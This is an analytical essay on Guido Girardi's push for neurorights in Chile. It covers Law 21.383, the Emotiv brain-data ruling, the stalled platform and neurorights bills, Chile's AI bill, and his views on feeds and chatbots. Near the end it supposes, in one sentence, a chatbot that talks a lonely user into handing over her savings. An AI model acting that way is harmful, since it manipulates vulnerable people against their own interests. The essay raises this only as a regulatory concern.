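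León's examples do not prove him right on this. He mentions the European Union's fines on Google and the Brazilian government's conflict with X as clashes between regulators and platforms. In Brazil, the Supreme Court had the legal means to act quickly and did so in 2024, blocking X for more than a month until the company complied with its orders. Girardi could also answer that the companies grew so powerful because nobody regulated them early.

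The United States is a harder case for him, because its government has the means to regulate these companies and has chosen to work with them. A quicker legislature would not change that, and might only give the companies what they want sooner. The X experiment also supports León, since the company alone decides how the ranking works. The chatbot experiments are less clear, because Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. If small groups can do the same, breaking up the big companies would not remove the danger.

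### What changed after March 2022

AI was part of Girardi's argument from the beginning. In the December 2020 speech, as recorded by the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, he called it the main challenge facing humanity and said humanity could not survive without it. The motion for the constitutional amendment already warned of a growing "digital authoritarianism". In August 2026 he told Marca Chile that technological acceleration was "beginning to render all institutions obsolete", repeating the point he had made about slow parliaments almost six years earlier.

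His complaint about social media has changed more. The 2021 bill is largely about platforms that censor their users, and about "funas", public accusations that can ruin a person's name without a fair hearing. It was meant to stop companies from deleting lawful posts. By 2026 Girardi was mostly objecting to what the platforms promote, and had begun to speak of "neuropopulism" and of a political right that profits from fear. Polarisation was not yet central to the case in 2021, though the bill mentions "false narratives" and one of the academics who drafted it wrote for Derecho UC's *Proyecto de ley sobre plataformas digitales* that platforms reinforce prejudice and radicalise opinion.

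Girardi's change of job probably explains some of this. Two of the bill's five sponsors, Juan Antonio Coloma and Francisco Chahuán, belonged to right-wing parties and would probably not have signed a text that blamed the right for exploiting fear. Senators on both sides also worried about censorship. Girardi has not needed their signatures since he left the Senate in March 2022. Trump has also returned to office and allied himself with technology companies, which might have made a critic of those companies more partisan even if he had stayed in the Senate.

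Girardi has also begun to speak of a loss of democratic conversation, and he says Congreso Futuro is helping to restore that conversation. He still supports using AI. In the same Marca Chile interview, he praised LatamGPT, a language model built in Latin America, and said that Chile should apply AI to mining, energy, food from the sea and astronomy. He also thinks Chile is an ideal place for large data centres. Google and Microsoft are among the companies that build such centres, so this plan could put more of Chile's infrastructure under the kind of private power León warns about.

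## The new rights and binding rules he asks for

Girardi wants a new human right that protects the mind, and binding limits on the companies that make neurotechnology, run platforms or build AI. His demands on neurotechnology and platforms were specific because, as a senator, he had to write bills about them. His demands on AI are much more general.

Four Chilean texts are relevant and easy to confuse. Even a law journal article, *Los neuroderechos ante la perplejidad de los avances científicos y tecnológicos* (Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo, 2026), gives the constitutional reform the file number of its companion bill.

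| Text | File number in Congress | Girardi's role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 21.383, the constitutional reform | 13.827-19 | Co-sponsor | In force since October 2021 |
| Neurorights bill | 13.828-19 | Co-sponsor | Not passed |
| Platform bill | 14.561-19 | Co-sponsor | Not passed |
| AI bill | 15.869 and 16.821, merged | None as a legislator | In the Senate |

### What he has proposed for platforms and AI

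The most detailed AI rules Girardi has put his name to are in the platform bill he and colleagues proposed in 2021. It would have given people the right to know whenever they are dealing with an algorithm or an AI, and required platforms to show whether a person or a machine had published a post. Users would have been able to demand understandable reasons for decisions about them and to switch off the program that made those decisions if the platform could work without it. Platforms would also have had to check their systems for bias and warn users about addictive content.

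The bill would have made platforms liable for all damage to their users, whether or not they were at fault. Judges could have doubled the compensation if a platform had broken the new law, and blocked it temporarily if it did so systematically. But another article exempted platforms from responsibility for users' posts unless they had failed to act diligently against content they knew was illegal. The bill does not specify how the two rules fit together.

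Camacho (2026), in *Regulación de plataformas en Chile*, calls the bill maximalist, technically imprecise and out of line with international standards, and argues that such proposals discourage debate. The criticism seems fair, since the bill's 15 articles cover fake news, data protection, dead users' profiles and contract law. The right to know about AI is one of the bill's clearer parts and could have been a separate, short bill.

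Girardi's recent statements on AI contain nothing this specific. In his June 2026 column, he wrote that the challenge was to put AI's advance "at the service of humanity", not to stop it. In August he asked for "firm ethical decisions". A headline on his June interview with CNN Chile refers to neuropopulism "without regulations", but those are the outlet's words. In the interview, he criticised Elon Musk and Peter Thiel for wanting a world without rules but proposed no particular rule.

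### Law 21.383 and its companion bill

Law 21.383 added two sentences to the article of the constitution that protects life and physical and mental integrity. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. The second leaves the rules for using technology on people to ordinary legislation, which must protect "especially" brain activity and the information that comes from it. The president promulgated the reform on 14 October 2021, and the official gazette published it on 25 October, the date most accounts give.

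The text does not list neurorights, set penalties, or mention free will, identity, consent or neurotechnology. Girardi's original version was closer to the "new human right" he describes. It linked integrity to individual identity and freedom, and barred any authority or individual from increasing, diminishing or disturbing that integrity "by means of any technological mechanism" without consent.

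Congress replaced nearly all of this, but Girardi kept describing the reform in the old terms. In CILAC's *Our challenge is to democratize the future* (2021), an interview for a Latin American science forum, he said the idea was to stop any authority from harming people's integrity "without due consent". The reform that came into force a month later does not mention consent.

The companion bill was supposed to supply the missing rules. *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología* (Reche Tello, 2021) outlines the bill's definitions, prohibitions, limits on what people can consent to, and duties for the state. The original version also applied Chile's organ donation law to brain data, which would have stopped people from selling it, just as they cannot sell a kidney. Congress had still not passed the bill when legal scholars wrote about the 2023 Emotiv ruling, and there is no sign that it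 has become law since. Chile therefore has a constitutional duty to protect brain data but no statute written to carry it out.

### Girardi against Emotiv

Girardi used the reform almost as soon as he left the Senate. Emotiv, based in San Francisco, sells a wireless headband called Insight. According to the judgment by the Corte Suprema de Chile (2023), Girardi bought an Insight on the company's website and received it at home on 21 March 2022. He opened an account in Emotiv's cloud and accepted its terms, then installed its software and accepted them again. The free licence did not let him export his recordings. He decided not to pay for the full version, recorded his brain activity anyway, and found that Emotiv had stored everything in its cloud.

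He sued in April 2022, according to *Historic data protection ruling*, a note by the law firm OlarteMoure. He used a *recurso de protección*, a quick procedure for people who say someone is violating their constitutional rights. His lawyers argued that the stored data exposed him to hacking, surveillance, resale and unauthorised reuse, and that someone might link anonymous recordings back to him. They also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research after users closed their accounts.

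Girardi asked the court for a new privacy policy for Chilean users, a halt to sales until Emotiv adopted one, the deletion of his own data, and any other measure it thought necessary.

Emotiv replied that he had given express consent and never withdrew it, though he could have at any time, and that the risks he alleged were hypothetical. It also said it kept research data only in anonymous form, which Chilean law treats as statistics and does not protect. The company accused him of exploiting the procedure for other ends.

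When the Santiago Court of Appeals asked about the Insight device, the Institute of Public Health and the health ministry answered that it needed no authorisation because it was not a medical product. The customs service said that the device did need a customs certificate, but that it could not find one. The court ruled against Girardi on 24 May 2023.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August, mainly over consent to research. A Chilean law on research with human beings requires specific, informed consent, and the judges held that a customer does not give it by accepting a product's terms. Emotiv therefore needed permission before using the recordings for research, even though it argued that the data was anonymous.

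The judges also relied on Law 21.383, which they called a direct mandate of protection, and on international declarations about science and human rights. They reasoned that brain activity had once been entirely private, or a matter for doctors, and that the authorities should examine a device like this before anyone sells it. They found violations of Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy.

The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset. It told the health and customs authorities to assess the device and make sure that its sale and handling of data followed the law. But it did not order a new privacy policy or stop sales, so the ruling did less for other users than for Girardi. It also did not find that the headset had read his thoughts or influenced him, or that anyone had misused his data.

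The judgment has the case number 105.065-2023, which also appears beside "Girardi / Emotiv INC" in a hearing list that the Poder Judicial de Chile (2023) issued two weeks earlier. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues (2024) give the number as 1.080–2020, which cannot be right, since Girardi did not have the headset in 2020.

### Whether Chile needed a new right

Some of the most detailed criticism came from three researchers at the University of Chile's centre for computer law. In *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral*, Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák (2021) argue that the constitution already covered the harm because it protected physical and mental integrity, and therefore the brain, whether brain activity is considered physical or mental. It also protected personal data, and brain data would count as sensitive data under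 the privacy law. They add that separate neurorights could weaken protection, because courts might find them harder to connect with human rights treaties and earlier case law.

The sponsors reply that rights develop in response to new threats. In their motion, as reproduced by the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, they note that two American lawyers set out a right to privacy in 1890, and that a right to control one's own data emerged in Germany after computers began to process personal records. Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo likewise see neurorights as a new category of human rights, made necessary by AI and non-medical brain devices.

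The German example supports the critics more than the sponsors. In 1983, Germany's constitutional court derived the right to control one's data from existing rights to dignity and personal freedom, without a constitutional amendment. Chilean judges could have derived protection for the brain in the same way.

The Emotiv ruling partly supports both sides. The Supreme Court relied mainly on a rule about consent to research that predated the reform. But the appeals court had ruled against Girardi with that rule already in force, and the Supreme Court cited the reform to explain why brain data deserved special care. The reform probably made the judges take the case more seriously, though the judgment does not show that he would have lost without it.

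### Vague wording and hypothetical harms

Zaror Miralles and colleagues also object that "brain activity" and "brain information" had no established meaning in Chilean law, and that the reform does not specify who must obey it. They quote the psychologist Diego Cosmelli, who doubts that protecting the brain is enough to protect a person's mental life. The sponsors deliberately left the right open so that later legislation could define it. That would be a good answer, but Congress has not passed the legislation.

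The complaint about who must obey has proved less serious, since the Supreme Court applied the constitution to a private foreign company without difficulty. The judges did not define brain activity either, but they hardly needed to, because an electrical recording from a headset is a very clear example. A watch that estimates stress from the wearer's pulse would be a harder case.

The critics had a weaker case when they called the dangers speculative. They cited Rómulo Fuentes, a neuroscientist at the University of Chile, who wrote in January 2021 that science was far from being able to decode or modify a thought. Implants have since decoded sentences that people only imagined saying. Fuentes was right about consumer headsets, but legislators who had waited for real cases before acting would now have them.

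The critics' strongest objection is to the version that Congress dropped. Girardi's text let the law "limit this right" and set the conditions for consent. They argue that this would have made it harder to challenge a future law that allowed interference with someone's mind without permission. If they are right, the rewrite removed a danger that Girardi and his co-sponsors had created by accident.

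### Politics or protection

Zaror Miralles and colleagues distinguish laws that answer a public need from laws that arise from circumstances and matter mainly to whoever proposes them. They place this reform closer to the second kind because its reasons came from "laboratory cases" rather than citizens' problems. Emotiv made a similar accusation about the lawsuit.

Prestige was part of the appeal. Girardi told Marca Chile that laws such as this one help to "completely transform our international reputation". His lawsuit also looks like a test case, which is a normal way to find out what a new right means. He bought the headset in the month he left office and, according to Emotiv, never asked the company to delete his data before suing. The reform was not his project alone, since it had sponsors from left and right and unanimous support in committee.

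In the CILAC interview, Girardi called neurorights "a first approach to legislate the future", so he would not accept that a law must wait for victims. That position answers the complaint about laboratory cases, but it does not explain the delay since. Congress has passed the part of the package that brought Chile attention and cost companies very little, but not the part that would restrict what companies may do. The critics' case seems stronger the longer those restrictions take to pass.

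### Chile's AI bill

Girardi did not write Chile's AI bill. Gabriel Boric's government sent it to Congress in May 2024, two years after Girardi left the Senate, and legislators merged it with an earlier parliamentary proposal (Centro de Políticas Públicas UC, 2025). CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that the Chamber of Deputies approved the merged text and sent it to the Senate.

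The bill follows the European Union's AI Act in sorting systems by risk. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) lists four levels, from unacceptable risk to no evident risk. The bill would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. Systems used in education, employment, health and policing would face stricter duties. Fines could reach 20,000 monthly tax units, very roughly 1.5 million US dollars.

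President José Antonio Kast's government wants a different law. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and looked to the United States and Singapore, where she sees more encouragement for investment, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). Corvalán reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) that experts warned the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

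Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that deals with Congress then raised legal, technical and fiscal objections to the new version. One dispute was over a tax break that would let technology firms write off their investments immediately.

The Senate's future committee, which Girardi once chaired, waited for the government's text, but it did not arrive. In early November 2026 the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general, agreeing to legislate but not yet on the details. The bill was then ready for the full Senate, with a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, including the government's.

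### Feeds and chatbots

Emotiv had recordings of Girardi's brain activity, whereas recommendation algorithms use records of clicks and chatbots use conversations. Girardi does not always accept this difference, and told CILAC that on platforms "data is extracted from your brain". That is true only in the loose sense that every click begins in someone's brain, as does every signature, purchase and vote. If all of these counted as brain data, the special protection would cover almost everything people do, and judges would have no way to apply it.

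The reform's first sentence offers a better basis for a claim because it requires technological development in general to respect mental integrity, whether or not a sensor is involved. A user could argue that a feed built to exploit fear violates that duty. She would still have to show a court what the feed had done to her, and the small average changes found in the experiments on feeds do not prove that a feed harmed any particular person.

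Girardi's original wording, which referred to "any technological mechanism", would have applied more easily to feeds and chatbots. But it would also have applied to much else. For example, a company might have needed special consent to offer a language app, because it increases its users' mental abilities.

The AI bill's ban on harmful manipulation fits his worries about social media and chatbots better than the constitutional reform does, because it concerns what a system does to people, whatever the source of its data. It would clearly cover a chatbot that talked a lonely user into handing over her savings. Political influence would be harder to cover, since a court would have to decide whether a changed vote is a harm. The bill may also miss foreign companies such as Emotiv, which sold its headset from California, since CNN Chile describes it as applying to companies domiciled in Chile.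 The platform bill avoided this gap by covering any platform that aims its content at the country.

The platform bill's right to know about AI would help people who mistake a machine for a person. It would do less for a voter who knows she is talking to a chatbot but doesn't know that a campaign has paid for its answers. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose who pays for political persuasion would address that problem more directly, and it would not involve measuring anyone's brain.

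### His support for AI

Girardi also promotes AI, and much of his support is consistent with his warnings. Using AI to run a mine or study galaxies does not manipulate anybody. He has also long objected to who controls technology companies. In 2021 he told CILAC that science and technology become very dangerous when left to business interests. LatamGPT, which he credits to cooperation between scientific and academic institutions, gives the region an alternative to Silicon Valley. It could still mislead its users, and the rules he wants for commercial systems should apply to it too.

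His support for data centres is harder to reconcile with the rest. In the June column he wrote that AI might bring an end to the human being as we know it, much as our ancestors put an end to *Homo erectus*. If he means this literally, the danger comes from the growing power of the systems, and companies build that power in data centres. Good rules on consent and advertising would not remove that danger. He could answer that the companies will build the centres somewhere anyway and that a host country can set conditions, though he named none when he recommended Chile to them in August.
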